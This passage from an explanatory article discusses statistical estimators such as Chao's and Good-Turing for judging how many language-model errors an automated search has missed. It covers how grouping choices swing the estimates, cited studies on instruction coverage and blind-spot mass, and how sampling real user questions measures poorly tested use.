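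*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for estimates of the total made in this way. The same data are regrouped into larger or smaller units, such as hours instead of quarter-hours, to see whether the estimated total stays about the same. The team could do this by merging its ten runs into five pairs. However, neither the repeated runs nor this check can reveal a kind of error that every run misses. If the mutator never writes questions about chemistry, the ten runs can agree closely while all missing the model's chemistry errors.

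### How grouping changes the answer

The similarity threshold matters here too, because the estimates depend on when two finds count as the same. The table shows the estimates for the team's 200 answers under three groupings. It uses a corrected form of Chao's estimator, $S+f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, where *S* is the number of groups found, because the original form divides by zero when no group has appeared exactly twice.

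| Answers count as the same if they share | Groups found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 20,100 |
| Cause | 40 | 12 | 8 | 6% | 47 |
| Kind of error | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |

So the same 200 answers can suggest that the search has barely begun or that it has finished. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found this with real data in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They wanted to know how many useful instructions one could add to a prompt for a given task, so their groups contain instructions, whereas the team's contain behaviours. For each of five benchmarks, a language model proposed 180 instructions in three batches, and a program grouped those with similar wording.

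When two instructions counted as the same only if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.5, nearly every instruction was in its own group, and the number of groups appeared unlimited. With a threshold of 0.25, the estimated total number of groups ranged from about 191 for one benchmark to about 550 for another. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether such a space appears to fill up depends on how the instructions are grouped rather than on the task.

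The estimated total also depended on the source of the instructions. For the same benchmark, it was 337 when a small Qwen model proposed them and 1,061 when a more capable model did. For a question-answering benchmark, the estimate ranged from 159 to 498 when one batch at a time was left out. The instructions in each batch were not independent draws because they came from a single process, and shuffling them before the calculation does not make them independent.

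One result suggests that rare finds can be important. On four of the five benchmarks tested, instructions found once improved performance more than those found three or more times. In the question-answering task, the average gain was 0.027 for the first group and 0.004 for the second. If rarely found behaviours are also more serious, an estimate of how many remain unfound will understate their importance.

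### Measuring what users will meet

Even an accurate estimate of what the search has missed wouldn't measure how often users will run into it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that Good-Turing estimates the chance that a fuzzer's next input will reveal something new when it is applied to the fuzzer's finds, and the chance that the next user will meet a new defect when it is applied to reports from a random sample of users. For the second estimate, the team would need to count every occurrence of each error in ordinary conversations, since a bug list with one entry per error would again make everything look new.

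Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to cases that have been seen, but not often enough to trust. Blind-spot mass is the share of real-world use that falls into states with fewer than τ examples in the data:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}$$

*P*(*x*) is how often state *x* occurs in use, and $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of *x* among *n* samples. With τ = 1, this is the chance of meeting a state with no examples, which Good-Turing estimates. Pal and colleagues also give a version that weights each state by how serious a failure there would be, so a rare but dangerous state can count for more than a common, harmless one.

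Pal and colleagues tested blind-spot mass on data from wearable motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on language models. Splitting one sensor data set into 14, then 44, then 78 states raised the blind-spot mass at the same values of τ. With τ = 5, it was about 95% in both a sensor data set and the hospital data, which they take as a sign that this is a general property of machine learning systems. But for that comparison they divided the sensor data more finely than elsewhere, and a fine enough division would push the blind-spot mass of any data set towards 100%. They also used each state's share of the sample as its probability, so states that never appear have a probability of zero and drop out of the calculation.

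The team could avoid several of these problems by taking *P* and *N* from different sources. It could draw 1,000 real user questions at random, sort them into the cells of its archive, and calculate what share falls into cells where the search has tested fewer than five questions. If 180 of them do, about 18% of use is poorly tested, and the team knows which cells to work on next. The search can be adaptive, because only the user questions need to be an independent sample. However, the cells must be based on something known from the question alone, such as its topic, because questions can't be sorted by kind of error until the model has answered them.

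However, a random sample of conversations cannot replace the search. An error that occurs once in a thousand conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand, but it would occur about a thousand times a day in a system with a million daily conversations.
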